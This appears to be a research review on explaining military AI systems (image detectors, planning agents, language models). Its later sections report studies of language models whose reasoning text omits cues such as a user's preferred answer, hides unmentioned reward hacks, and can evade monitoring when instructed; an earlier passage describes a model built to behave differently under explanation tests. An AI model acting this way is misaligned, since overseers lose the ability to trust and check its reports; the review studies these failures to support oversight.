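A more direct approach is to cover part of the image and see whether the score falls. D-RISE, a method for detectors, repeatedly covers random parts of the image and records how each detection changes. This takes far more computing than Grad-CAM but needs no access to the model's weights, so a force could use it on a model whose workings the supplier keeps secret.

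Suppose a tester masks the barrel shape and the engine heat, separately and together. The launcher score is 0.90 with both visible, 0.50 with only the barrel, 0.30 with only the heat, and 0.10 with neither. Masking the barrel lowers the score by 0.60, and masking the heat lowers it by 0.40. These drops add up to 1.00, but the two features together raise the score by only 0.80. Each feature raises the score more when the other is visible, and masking them one at a time counts that joint effect twice.

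Masking can also expose a fault in a whole model. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) tested networks on MSTAR, a public set of radar images of ten types of military vehicle. On full images, a network was right 99.1 percent of the time. Shaya then blanked out the vehicle in every image, leaving a frame of background 16 pixels wide, and retrained the network. It still named the correct vehicle 73.3 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for guessing. The backgrounds in the training and test images were similar enough for the network to identify many of the vehicles from the background alone.

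This shortcut lowers accuracy when the background changes. Shaya trained networks on simple scenes and tested them on cluttered ones, using a newer dataset of 40 civilian vehicle types. Their accuracy was 22.8 percent with full images and 30.8 percent with the background blanked out. Heiligers and Huizing had found the same weakness years earlier using Grad-CAM heat maps. In their study, as summarised by Shaya, a network with 97.6 percent accuracy relied on the background for six of the ten MSTAR classes.

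Masking the background leaves a vehicle on a blank field, unlike any image the model was trained on. Shaya cites work by Belloni and colleagues in which removing the background cut a trained classifier's accuracy from 98 to 33 percent. That could mean the classifier relied on the background, or only that the unfamiliar blank surroundings caused errors. When Shaya trained a network on images of the vehicle alone, it reached 98.5 percent. Retraining on masked images makes them familiar but produces a different model, and its accuracy shows what information a region contains rather than what the fielded model used. Filling the masked area with plausible terrain reduces the problem without retraining.

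### Local surrogate models

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) approximates an opaque model near a single image with a simple model that people can read. *Det-LIME* (2026) adapts it to detectors, using drone images of seals and seabirds. The method divides the image into superpixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels. It makes many copies with different patches altered, runs the detector on each, and fits a simple model that predicts the detector's score from which patches were left unaltered. Each patch's weight in the simple model is its importance. A final step concentrates the importance map around the detection's box, which makes the map easier to read but might also dim an influential patch of background, such as mud some distance from the vehicle.

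With the launcher's four scores, and barrel and heat each set to 1 if visible and 0 if masked, the best-fitting simple model is:

score = 0.05 + 0.50 × barrel + 0.30 × heat

The sum is wrong by 0.05 for every version of the picture, because a plain sum cannot represent two features that strengthen each other. LIME normally gives more weight to copies that resemble the original. If the analyst halves a copy's weight for each masked feature, the importance of the barrel becomes 0.53 and that of the heat 0.33, even though the model and the picture are the same.

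Real images have dozens or hundreds of patches, too many to try every combination, so LIME tries a random sample of combinations. As a result, two runs on the same image can produce different maps. Taking more samples reduces the differences, and the program can report how well the simple model fits the detector. The operator needs to see the quality of the fit along with the map.

Developers can also use LIME. *LIME-Assisted Automatic Target Recognition with SAR Images* (2023) uses an interpretability measure to choose which old radar images to keep when a network learns new targets.

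### Shapley values

The double counting in the masking example has a well-known solution from game theory. In the 1950s, Lloyd Shapley worked out how to divide a team's winnings among its members. SHAP, a family of methods based on this idea, treats the parts of an input as the team. A part's Shapley value is the average amount it adds to the score, over every order in which the parts could be revealed.

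Revealing the barrel first raises the score from 0.10 to 0.50, a gain of 0.40. Revealing it after the engine heat raises the score from 0.30 to 0.90, a gain of 0.60. The barrel's share is the average of these gains, 0.50. The engine heat adds 0.20 if it comes first and 0.40 if it comes second, so its share is 0.30. The two shares add up to 0.80, the total rise from the baseline of 0.10 to the final score of 0.90.

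For any number of parts, the formula is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of parts that leaves out part i. Here v(S) is the score when only the parts in S are visible, and n is the number of parts. The factor in the first bracket is the fraction of orderings in which exactly the parts in S come before i. Twenty parts have more than a million subsets, so SHAP programs estimate the answer from a sample.

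A single share also doesn't show how the parts work together. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, report the interaction separately. For the launcher, the interaction is 0.90 − 0.50 − 0.30 + 0.10 = 0.20, which the Shapley values split evenly between barrel and heat. An operator might want to know this figure, since a launcher with a cold engine loses the heat's own contribution and part of the barrel's.

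Li and colleagues calculated how much the vehicle, its radar shadow and the background each contributed to the output of eight networks trained on MSTAR. The background's share ranged from 27 to 50 percent. Choosing the network with the highest test accuracy, 98.2 percent, would have meant choosing the one that relied most on the background.

In *Improving Object Detection by Modifying Synthetic Data with Explainable AI*, Mital, Malzard and colleagues (2024) from the Alan Turing Institute and the US Army Research Laboratory used SHAP to repair a detector. In night-time infrared images of eight vehicle types, the detector sometimes mistook a civilian SUV for a BTR-70, a Soviet armoured personnel carrier. The team covered parts of each image with 1,000 random masks and averaged the resulting SHAP maps over 50 images. The maps highlighted the SUV's side and rear when the detector was right,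 but its hot bonnet when the detector was wrong. From certain angles, the bonnet appears in the same place as the BTR-70's hot exhaust.

The team then made the bodywork of the computer-generated SUVs in the training data look more realistic and retrained the detector. The number of SUVs it mistook for BTR-70s fell from 57 to 24. This is good evidence that the maps had shown the cause, though comparing the repair with an equally large but arbitrary change to the images would test it better. Making the engine unrealistically dark in the generated images also helped with a second confusion, involving an anti-aircraft vehicle.

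Mital and colleagues found the fault by comparing averaged maps for several kinds of cases, which an operator looking at one launcher could not do. Time is also an obstacle, because a detector that processes 30 images a second would need over half a minute for 1,000 masked copies. *DetDSHAP* (2025) describes a version for detectors that work from drone cameras, and also uses the contribution scores to remove parts of the network that matter little, which reduces the computing load.

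Choosing what to put in place of a missing part is a persistent difficulty. Setting pixels to zero makes them black, which looks like a shadow in a radar image, so Li and colleagues used random noise instead. Suppose a tester of the launcher model fills the engine area with the vehicle's average temperature instead of black, and the barrel-only score rises from 0.50 to 0.60 while the other scores stay the same. The barrel's share becomes 0.55 and the heat's becomes 0.25. No replacement is neutral, so the best a tester can do is try several and state which were used.

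### Infrared, colour or both

An explanation can also attribute an output to whole sensors. An operator who knows that the launcher label depends almost entirely on infrared will worry about burning wreckage nearby or a decoy with a heater.

A detector that combines infrared and visible images can depend much more on one than the other. *On Modality Incomplete Infrared-Visible Object Detection* (2025) tested detectors with one camera switched off at a time. With only visible images, a detector called DAMS-DETR scored 28.4 percent on the standard measure of detection accuracy. The poor quality of those images explains some of the shortfall, but a detector redesigned to cope with a missing sensor scored 37.8 percent on the same images. At least nine points of the shortfall therefore came from DAMS-DETR's dependence on infrared. Visible light mattered more on another dataset, so a force cannot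 assume that the same sensor always dominates.

Switching a camera off measures how much a detector depends on it on average, but doesn't explain why the detector gave a particular label. *Modality Dominance-Aware Optimization for Embodied RGB-Infrared Perception* (2026) tracks the balance between sensors during training with an index that combines how varied each sensor's features are with how strongly small changes to them affect the detector's errors. The index helps developers but doesn't give the operator an explanation to view. *From transparency to trust* (2026), the plan of a doctoral project on defence AI, includes an explanation method that would show how much infrared-and-colour detectors depend on each sensor as conditions vary.

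### Disagreement and manipulation

The four scores for the launcher are enough to produce four different accounts of it.

| Method | Barrel | Heat | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reveal one feature, starting from the baseline | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Mask one feature, starting from the full image | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| LIME, with a copy's weight halving for each masked feature | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.87 |
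| Shapley values | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.80 |

None of the four explanations contains an error. Masking tests whether the label would stay the same if a feature were hidden, while Shapley values divide the credit among the features. All four rank the barrel above the heat, but with more features and closer scores, the order can also differ between methods. An operator who sees two conflicting maps has no way to choose between them, and a supplier who can choose the method can pick the one that makes the system look best.

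One way to check any ranking is to see whether removing its top regions lowers the score faster than removing random regions. This check has the same problems as masking. Testing on images where the correct answer is known in advance, like the two-object pictures, avoids those problems, but a force would have to make its own images with military vehicles.

Explanations can also be deliberately distorted. Adebayo and colleagues cite two teams, led by Ghorbani and by Kindermans, that manipulated heat maps. LIME, SHAP and masking have a further weakness because they test the model on artificial images. A dishonest supplier could build a model that relies on the tube when it detects artificial patches but on the mud in ordinary use. The maps would then hide its reliance on the mud. This deception is harder when the tests use real images. Testers could film the same launcher on tarmac, with a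 cold engine, and under a cover that blocks its heat, then compare the model's scores with those expected from the explanations.

### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the input that would have produced a different output. To find one, the program searches for the input closest to the original that receives another label. For the launcher, the explanation might be "Without the tube, the label would have been *lorry*." The operator can then zoom in on the tube and check whether it is really a load of pipes.

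The features that explain a label depend on the score required for it, so a commander who lowers this threshold can also change the explanation. If the model labels an object a launcher at any score above 0.60, hiding either the barrel or the heat removes the label, because the score falls to 0.30 without the barrel and to 0.50 without the heat. If the threshold is 0.40, only hiding the barrel removes it.

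Usually many different changes to an input would flip the classifier's label, and the smallest is often useless as an explanation. An image network's label can flip when scattered pixels change too slightly for anyone to notice, but an operator learns nothing about launchers from that. Developers can restrict the search to changes that could really happen, such as a lowered tube or a cooler engine. They could generate these with three-dimensional vehicle models like those that Mital and colleagues used for their training images. Armed forces would need to guard the results, because an enemy could use a list of changes that make a launcher look like a lorry to plan camouflage.

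Counterfactual explanations suit systems that score people, where there is no image to highlight. A risk predictor might flag someone and explain that the score would have been below the threshold if the person had not moved house three times that year. An officer who knows that bombing has displaced half the district would then have a specific reason to object, which a score of 83 alone would not provide.

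### Similar examples and prototypes

The system can also show the operator stored images that the model treats as similar. The network turns each picture into a list of numbers, and the program finds the known vehicles whose lists are closest to that of the new image. For example, the operator might see a drone image beside images of three confirmed launchers and compare them, which analysts already know how to do.

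*Towards Explainable Visual Vessel Recognition Using Fine-Grained Classification and Image Retrieval* (Karus, Schwenker and colleagues, 2024) compared this kind of matching with ordinary classification on pictures of warships. On a set of 137 ship classes, both were right more than 99 percent of the time. On a harder set that also included submarines and aircraft, the best classifier reached 65.8 percent and the best matching method 55.4 percent. Matching is more flexible, however, because a force could add a newly sighted vehicle by storing a few pictures of it.

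The weakness is that the model itself determines which images count as similar. It may retrieve three confirmed launchers because they too stood in mud, and an operator who saw them would probably feel reassured. Combining the matches with heat maps, as Karus and colleagues did, can help reveal this. The search also always returns a match, even when the library has no example of the true vehicle. Shaya's radar networks had a similar problem. When the training data covered the test angle for most vehicle types but not for a few, accuracy on those few was 9.0 percent, compared with 22.4 percent when the data covered that angle for no type. The networks labelled most of the missing vehicles as types that the data did cover from that angle. A minimum similarity, below which the display shows "no match", would guard against some of these errors.

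Prototypes build the comparison into the model. In the detector of Xiang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *PIEDet*, each class has a prototype, a learned list of numbers that represents its typical features. At each position in the image, the network compares the local features z with the launcher prototype p:

score = σ(⟨z, p⟩ + b)

The angle brackets denote similarity, b is a constant for the class, and σ scales the result to between 0 and 1. The similarities that determine the label also form the heat map, so no separate program has to reconstruct the reasons afterwards. Xiang and colleagues criticise after-the-fact maps because these maps are not guaranteed to match the model's internal process.

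The prototype design removes one source of error, but it makes less of the model readable than it may seem. The features z still come from a deep network, and the prototype is a list of numbers rather than a picture of a launcher. The map shows where the image matched the prototype. If the prototype has come to represent the look of churned mud, the operator can infer this only from where the bright patches appear on the map.

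### Models built to be readable

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that high-stakes decisions should use models that people can understand from the start. She reasoned that an after-the-fact explanation must be wrong in some cases, because an explanation that always matched the model would make the model unnecessary. She also disputes the common belief that understandable models are less accurate, and her objection applies especially to data with meaningful entries such as age or number of arrests.

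Selvaraju and colleagues take the opposite view and describe a typical trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. They offer a little evidence for it. An earlier heat-map method required a simplified network, whose classification error rate was about three percentage points higher than the original's. Grad-CAM's advantage was that it didn't change the network. Karus and colleagues' results for warships on their harder test set also suggest a trade-off.

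Other recent results support Rudin. Xiang and colleagues report that prototypes raised detection accuracy by between 1.6 and 4.8 percent over their baseline on three sets of dark or foggy images. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *An Interpretable Two-Stage Feature Decomposition Method for Deep Learning-based SAR ATR*, built a radar recogniser whose output is a weighted sum of physical components of the vehicle's reflection, and report accurate results on four benchmarks. Models that can exploit familiar backgrounds score misleadingly well on benchmarks, so new terrain would be a harder test for both designs. These comparisons do not establish a general rule about accuracy. How much accuracy an interpretable model loses, if any, depends on the task and on the opaque model it is compared with, and a buyer can measure the difference by asking for both kinds of model.

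For the launcher, the most useful design may be the one in *Part-aided military vehicle detection* (Henkel, Keilbach and colleagues, 2024), which finds a vehicle's visible parts and classifies the vehicle from them. The operator might see "launch tube, four axles, stabilising legs", each with its own box, and could reject the label if the tube turned out to be a drainpipe. Henkel and colleagues report significant improvements over a baseline model, particularly when training images are few, and the method can classify some vehicles it was never trained on. The part detectors are still opaque, but a person can check each detected part by looking at the image. Such a model would struggle with a launcher under netting or a good decoy that has all the right parts.

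Rudin's argument is even stronger for systems that score people. Their inputs are already entries in a table, so a short scorecard could list the points for each one. An officer could see, for example, that frequent moves added 20 points and a shared phone added 15. Before the system entered service, a lawyer could ask why either should count towards a decision to kill. If an opaque model cannot clearly outperform that scorecard on cases where the truth is known, there is little reason to accept its opacity.

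## How can planning agents and language models explain what they recommend?

An officer who doubts a recommended supply route has no outcome to check it against before the convoy leaves, whereas an analyst who doubts an image label can look at the picture again.

Suppose a battalion needs ammunition by 17:00, and a planning tool recommends sending it by the river road when the commander expected the hill road. The recommendation depends on a series of choices, including when to leave and which bridge to cross, and on forecasts of travel times and ambushes. It also depends on how the tool's developers weighed speed against losses, and the commander may disagree with that weighting.

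A series of choices is hard to explain because the reason for a bad outcome may lie well before it. *ACTER*, a method that searches an agent's past decisions for explanations, illustrates this with a car crash (*ACTER* (2024)). A method that looks only at the last moment might report that changing lanes would have prevented the crash. If another vehicle was in that lane, the car could not have moved there, and the useful explanation is an earlier decision. Likewise, a convoy that reaches a destroyed bridge at 15:30 may have no good options left. Heat maps and SHAP values can show which inputs affected a single choice, but not where that choice would lead.

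### Splitting the score into parts

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error, usually in a simulator. It receives numerical rewards for good results and penalties for bad ones. Training adjusts the agent's policy, the rule for choosing an action in each situation, so that the agent collects more reward. Many agents estimate each action's Q-value, the total future reward expected from taking that action now and following the policy afterwards.

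A Q-value of 40 for the river road and 28 for the hill road gives the officer no reason for the choice. Reward decomposition keeps a separate estimate for each type of reward:

Q(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + … + Qₙ(s, a)

Here s is the situation, a is the action and n is the number of reward types. The display usually shows the parts as bars. For the convoy, they might be:

| Expected reward | River road | Hill road | Difference |
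|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery on time | 60 | 45 | +15 |
| Vehicle losses | −12 | −5 | −7 |
| Fuel | −8 | −12 | +4 |
| Total | 40 | 28 | +12 |

The officer can now see that the river road scores higher because it is faster, even though the agent predicts heavier losses there. A commander who counted losses three times as heavily would score the river road at 16 and the hill road at 18, and choose the hill road. The new totals are approximate, because an agent trained with the heavier penalty might also make different choices along the way.

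The bars come from the same network whose output the officer doubts. If ambushes were too rare in the simulator, the agent will underestimate losses, and the bars will repeat the error. Developers also have to choose the reward types before training, so no bar will show harm to civilians on the road unless one of those types covers it.

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) tested reward bars on 124 people who watched an agent play a simple strategy game. Only participants who saw the bars together with heat maps understood the agent significantly better than those who saw neither. Because bars take time to read, *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) showed them beside still images instead of video, so participants did not see what led up to each decision.

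### Why this route and not that one

People who question a plan usually have an alternative in mind. In *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021) showed 15 people plans for three scenarios and collected 168 questions. About 90 percent were contrastive questions about a particular choice, such as why the plan used one action rather than another. Only 11 asked "how" or "what". Users of a new tool may start with broader questions. The paper also describes an automated drilling project in which users first asked mainly about the planner's model, then about particular actions once they understood the model.

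In their method, the user asks a contrastive question, and the software turns it into a constraint and adds it to the planning problem. The same planner solves the new problem, and the user compares the new plan with the original.

In the convoy example, the recommended plan leaves at 14:00 and covers 100 km of river road at 40 km/h, arriving at 16:30. The officer asks, "Why the river road rather than the hill road?" The tool rules out the river road and plans again. The new plan also leaves at 14:00 but covers 120 km at 30 km/h and arrives at 18:00. The contrastive explanation is that the hill road would make the delivery an hour late.

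The officer can check the facts behind that difference without knowing how the planner searches for routes. The river route crosses a bridge that the tool's database lists as open, but the entry is three days old. The officer could call the engineers or look at a drone picture from that morning to find out whether the bridge is still open. If it is down, an 80 km detour at the same speed adds two hours, and the convoy arrives at 18:30, later than by the hill road.

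A second question might change the decision even if the bridge is open. In both plans, the convoy leaves at 14:00 because the database lists that as the time loading ends. An officer who knows that the trucks will be ready at 13:00 can enter the new time and ask for the hill road again. The convoy would then arrive at 17:00, exactly on time, with lower expected losses. The river road would leave an hour and a half to spare, so the commander has to decide whether that margin is worth the extra risk.

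Krarup and colleagues attribute disagreements over plans to differences between the user's and the planner's models of the situation, differences in their preferences, and limits in either one's reasoning. They accept that some users will end up convinced that their own plan is better than any the planner can produce. That need not be a failure, since the method aims at understanding rather than agreement.

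A contrastive explanation does not expose an error that both plans share, such as an ambush forecast that is badly wrong for the whole district. A forecast is also much harder to test than the state of a bridge. The user and the planner also need a common vocabulary. An officer who knows that a market will block the road at noon may have to express this as a ban on using that stretch between certain hours.

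Many reinforcement-learning agents have no explicit planning problem to solve again. Developers can instead force the alternative action in a simulator and let the agent continue from there. This comparison can be unfair because an agent that seldom took hill roads in training may handle them badly, which would make the river road look better than it is.

Some agents plan by building a tree of possible moves and replies before they act. *Identifying Reasoning Flaws in Planning-Based RL Using Tree Explanations* (2021) describes how a team of AI experts and developers found flaws in an agent by checking single steps in such trees against common sense. In a convoy planner's tree, an officer might notice a branch in which the enemy abandons a strong position for no reason, which would cast doubt on every score that depends on that step. However, the people in the case study knew AI well, and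 a logistics officer might find a large tree much harder to use.

### Summaries and replays of key decisions

An explanation of one route says little about how the agent behaves on other days. A policy summary shows a selection of its decisions instead. HIGHLIGHTS, a well-known method, produces short video clips of the moments when the choice of action matters most. It measures importance as the gap between the best and worst Q-values:

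I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

At the fork between the two roads, the importance is 40 − 28 = 12. On a straight stretch where every available speed has nearly the same value, the importance is close to zero, so the summary would show the fork. But importance depends on the agent's estimates. An agent that has never learned about mines will give a mined verge no special value, and the summary may leave out the moment an officer would most want to see.

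People's preferences don't reliably show which summary helps them most. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) compared a new way of summarizing the behavior of agent teams with side-by-side flowcharts. Participants answered questions about the agents' coordination better with the new summaries, but their ratings showed little preference for them. The researchers suspect that participants liked the flowcharts' familiar layout.

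Armies already hold after-action reviews of exercises, going through what happened and why. *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) describes AAR/AI, which adapts these reviews to reinforcement-learning agents and treats each replay as an attempt to prove the agent wrong. A reviewer could stop the convoy replay at the fork, predict the agent's choice, then check what it does. Repeated wrong predictions would show that the reviewer doesn't yet understand the agent well enough to supervise it.

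Changing the replay can reveal more than showing it unaltered. Rachum and colleagues describe an experiment with a Space Invaders agent that could not see its own ship. Without help, 57 percent of non-experts identified the flaw, and 90 percent did after seeing counterfactual versions of the scene. A force could move the bridge or the enemy in a recorded exercise and see whether the recommended route changes as it should.

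Rachum and colleagues also propose a stricter test of explanation methods. A coding agent would use one explanation method to repair a deliberately broken reinforcement-learning agent, and the method's score would depend on how well the repaired agent performed. The planned faults include a temperature sensor that reads 5°C too high. In August 2026 the test was still a design without results, and a method that helps a coding agent make repairs may not help an officer choose a road.

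### The RELAX project

The US Air Force Research Laboratory awarded $1.8 million for RELAX (Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Explainability), according to Charles River Analytics' *New AI framework aims to bring explainability to autonomous decision-making*. The company is developing an "explanation dictionary" of concepts that operators understand, and uses causal models to connect an agent's internal decision-making to those concepts. The interface is intended to show which features were critical to a decision and what the agent predicts will happen.

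Jeff Druce, the project's principal investigator, described the adaptive part in a 2025 episode of the military electronics podcast From the Crows' Nest. He said a general and an AI specialist need different explanations, and even people in similar jobs may prefer text or graphs. He found counterfactuals especially helpful, such as the explanation that an agent would have taken a different defensive posture if the enemy's health had been below a certain percentage.

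Druce also described an experiment with an agent that his team had altered to perform well in some situations and badly in others. Participants who saw explanations understood the agent better, made better decisions about when to use it, and trusted it more. JED's *FTCN Replay* (2025) presents these as results of RELAX, but in the interview Druce attributes them to an earlier project. Neither the interview nor the company's announcement gives results for RELAX.

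The improvement in choosing when to use the agent is the most valuable of the three findings because it is a sign of calibrated trust. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for Increasing User Trust in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Druce, Harradon and Tittle, 2021) also reports that explanations significantly increased users' trust and acceptance, but a rise in trust alone does not show that the trust is calibrated.

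Adapting an explanation can also introduce errors. If the causal model fits the network poorly, an explanation such as "avoids the hills because of ambush risk" may be easy for an officer to understand but false. RELAX would need to show that its simplest explanations are as faithful as its most technical ones.

Other defence researchers are working on the same problem. The University of Melbourne's *Explaining AI decisions* reports that people performed better on a resource-allocation task, and trusted the planning agent more, when given explanations. The university followed this with a three-year project on complex maritime scenarios, together with Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group. The Swiss university SUPSI reports that Selmonaj and Antonucci won a best-paper award at a NATO symposium for work on explaining agents that control fleets of military aircraft.

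### Four things a language model can show

A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or fragment of a word. Staff can ask one to summarise intelligence reports or draft a plan, and it can produce an explanation as fluently as the plan. *From Hype to Reality* (Lynch and Niss, 2026) follows an American airman who used such models for three months, both as an everyday assistant and to write a tactical application. The paper reports significant gaps between companies' demonstrations and operational reality.

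Suppose the officer's planning tool is a language model that processes the day's reports and recommends the river road. It could support that recommendation with four kinds of material.

| What the officer sees | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Cited sources | A document supports a stated fact | Whether the document is still correct, and whether it affected the recommendation |
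| A rationale written afterwards | There is an argument for the route that the officer can check | Whether that argument led to the recommendation |
| Reasoning text | What the model wrote on the way to its answer | Whether the text omits something that determined the answer |
| Readings of internal activity | The network contains certain information and, if an intervention changes the answer, uses it | What else affected the answer |

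Cited sources are the most useful of these for checking facts, because the officer does not have to trust the model. The officer can read the engineers' report to check whether the bridge was listed as open, and on what date. But the officer won't see a contradictory report that the model did not cite, so someone still has to search for one.

Language models do not reliably show what their answers rest on. In *LLM Forensic Evaluation* (2026), Nias, Aryal and colleagues collected human ratings of 240 answers to decision-support questions, including how to respond to an approaching ship. On a five-point scale, the answers averaged at least 3.4 for plausibility and for whether someone could act on them, but only 2.43 for showing their sources, assumptions or reasoning. The raters agreed poorly with one another, so the exact averages deserve little weight. The combination is still worrying for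 a headquarters, because busy staff are likely to accept a plausible and practical answer.

### Rationales written afterwards

When an officer asks a language model why it recommended the river road, the model generates new text. It may give a good argument about travel time even if it picked that road because the colonel favoured it in a message. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) calls such self-explanations "questionably faithful" and points to models' tendency to agree with users, invent facts and follow biases. The model may also give a different answer and rationale when the same question is run again.

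Rationales are not worthless, however. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested whether a model's explanation of one answer helps other models predict what it will do in similar cases. The measure is the share of wrong predictions that the explanation corrects:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise prediction accuracy from 70 to 80 percent, they remove 0.10/0.30, or about 33 percent, of the errors, and that share is the gain. The measured gains ranged from 11.0 to 36.5 percent, so even the best explanations left almost two-thirds of the errors. Models made these predictions, and officers might benefit more or less from the explanations.

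The officer can test a rationale by changing the question. If the model switches to the hill road when the officer removes the colonel's preference from the message, travel time was not the only reason. The officer should run each version several times, because a single switch could be chance.

### What reasoning text leaves out

Many current models write out a chain of thought, or reasoning text, before they answer. The model generates its answer with this text as part of its input, so the text can affect the answer in a way that a rationale written afterward cannot. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) describes three ways the text can still mislead. It may justify an answer that was already fixed, let the network do computation that the words do not describe, or hide information in the choice of words.

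Each problem needs a different test. Researchers can insert a cue that changes the answer and see whether the text mentions it. They can remove or damage steps and see whether performance falls, as it should if the steps matter. To look for hidden information, they can rephrase the text without changing its meaning. If performance then drops, it depended partly on the exact wording.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, used the first test on 12 models with publicly available weights. He asked them 498 multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a user's suggested answer. He then checked whether the reasoning text acknowledged the hint's influence in the 10,276 cases where the hint changed the answer. The best model's text did so 89.9 percent of the time and the worst model's 39.7 percent. Earlier tests by Chen and colleagues, which Young cites, found rates of 25 percent for Claude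 3.7 Sonnet and 39 percent for DeepSeek-R1.

How often the models acknowledged a hint in their reasoning depended heavily on the kind of hint. They acknowledged hints that appealed to their tendency to agree with the user only 53.9 percent of the time. Such hints are the nearest equivalent to a colonel's stated preference, and these preferences are common in a headquarters. Young also searched for keywords and found acknowledgements in about 87.5 percent of reasoning texts but only 28.6 percent of final answers. Keyword counts are crude, but the gap suggests that an officer who sees only the answer misses much of the available warning.

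These percentages depend on who or what judges the cases. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) explains that researchers can't easily settle such differences because, without knowing the model's true reasoning, they have no standard against which to check the measures.

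Training can make omissions more common. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes Google's safety card for its Gemini 4 Argon model on a small training run that put direct pressure on a model's reasoning text. According to the card, the share of reward hacks (shortcuts to a high score) that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent during the run.

The evidence on the newest models is mixed. Davies and Bearman report that Anthropic's audits still find unfaithful reasoning, though less in more powerful models. OpenAI reported a substantial decrease in how well people can monitor the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. OpenAI found that the model could evade monitoring when instructed to, but saw no evidence of reasoning hidden in ordinary-looking text. No leading developer publishes results for all three kinds of unfaithfulness.

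An armed force may not receive the original reasoning text. Developers have reasons to withhold it, since competitors could train models on it and it sometimes contains dangerous information. Davies and Bearman recommend giving governments and other qualified outsiders access to the raw text. A summary could leave out the colonel's influence even if the original text mentioned it.

### Reading internal activity

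Researchers can also look for information inside the network. A common tool is a probe, a small classifier trained on the network's internal values:

p = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of values at one layer, w and b are learned from labelled examples, and σ scales the result to between 0 and 1. A probe trained on enough examples of open and destroyed bridges might detect that the network represents the bridge as destroyed even though the route is described as clear in the answer. That would be a strong reason to stop and check. But the network may contain the information without using it, so researchers also remove or alter the relevant values and see whether the answer changes.

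Evidence of this kind doesn't necessarily give an operator a usable warning. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied three models with public weights. On software security questions, probes and interventions indicated that certain internal information influenced the models, but a monitor that had the reference answer did no better than always guessing the most common category. On factual questions with a hint from an authority, however, the monitor could tell which answers had changed, but seven analyses of the network failed to isolate a compact mechanism behind the change.

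Rachum and colleagues cite Pando, a 2026 test in which most methods that look inside a model did no better than asking it ordinary questions with the same budget. For now, probes are better suited to specialists investigating a particular suspicion than to an officer who has to send a convoy.

The US Air Force is paying for research, called RELAX, that connects an agent's internal decision-making to human concepts. RELAX concerns reinforcement-learning agents and is still in development, so it is not evidence that any armed force uses internal readings of a language model in operations. To get such readings, a force would need access to the model's internal values, either by running a model with public weights or by requiring access in a supplier's contract.

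## What should the operator's display show?

An analyst who has a few seconds for each vehicle label can't study a heat map or question a language model. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a study by the National Academies, a US scientific advisory body, distinguishes display transparency from explainability. Display transparency gives the operator a real-time understanding of what the system is doing. Explainability provides the logic or factors behind an action or recommendation after the fact.

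The study committee believes that people in fast, time-limited operations will decide mainly from the live display. Explanations will help them mainly by improving their understanding of the system for later missions. Staff who have time to study a recommendation before acting, like the officer planning a convoy, can use both the display and explanations. This is the committee's opinion, not an experimental result, and the committee acknowledges that some researchers disagree. They think busy operators can't take in even a live display about the AI, so training, briefings and after-action reviews will have to provide that understanding.

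### Three levels of information

The most widely tested plan for a live display is the situation-awareness-based agent transparency (SAT) model, which Chen and colleagues proposed in 2014. Bhaskara (2017), in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*, a review for Australia's defence science agency, traces it to a theory of how people keep track of a changing situation. They perceive what is there, understand what it means and project what will happen next. The model has a level of information for each step. Suppose a planning agent recommends sending an uncrewed boat instead of a drone to search a harbour:

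| Level | What the display adds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Current action and goal | Sending the boat to search the harbour |
| 2 | Reasoning | The boat is harder to detect, and stealth has the highest weight |
| 3 | Projected outcome and its uncertainty | Arrival in 18 minutes, or 25 if fog slows the boat |

An operator who sees the second level may notice that the commander has since put speed ahead of stealth. The third level lets the operator compare the agent's assumption about fog with the latest weather report. But every addition takes time to read, so a fuller display could overload the operator.

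### Experiments with uncrewed vehicles

*Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016) tested this in a simulation. Participants commanded a mixed group of uncrewed vehicles, and an agent recommended a first-choice and a second-choice plan for each mission. Everyone did eight missions with the first level alone, eight with the first two and eight with all three. In three of every eight missions, outside information, such as the commander's intent or new intelligence, made the agent's first choice wrong.

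Adding the reasoning increased correct use of the agent by 11 percent and correct rejection of its bad plans by 12 percent, according to figures the National Academies quote. Adding projections and uncertainty increased correct use by only another 2 percent, but correct rejection by another 14 percent. Neither workload nor response time increased.

Higher trust alone can't explain these results, because people who simply trusted the agent more would have rejected fewer bad plans. But the set-up helped operators catch bad plans. The agent's errors came from outside information, so operators could find them by comparing its reasoning with the commander's intent or the intelligence. An analyst whose classifier has mistaken churned mud for a launcher gets no message that reveals the mistake.

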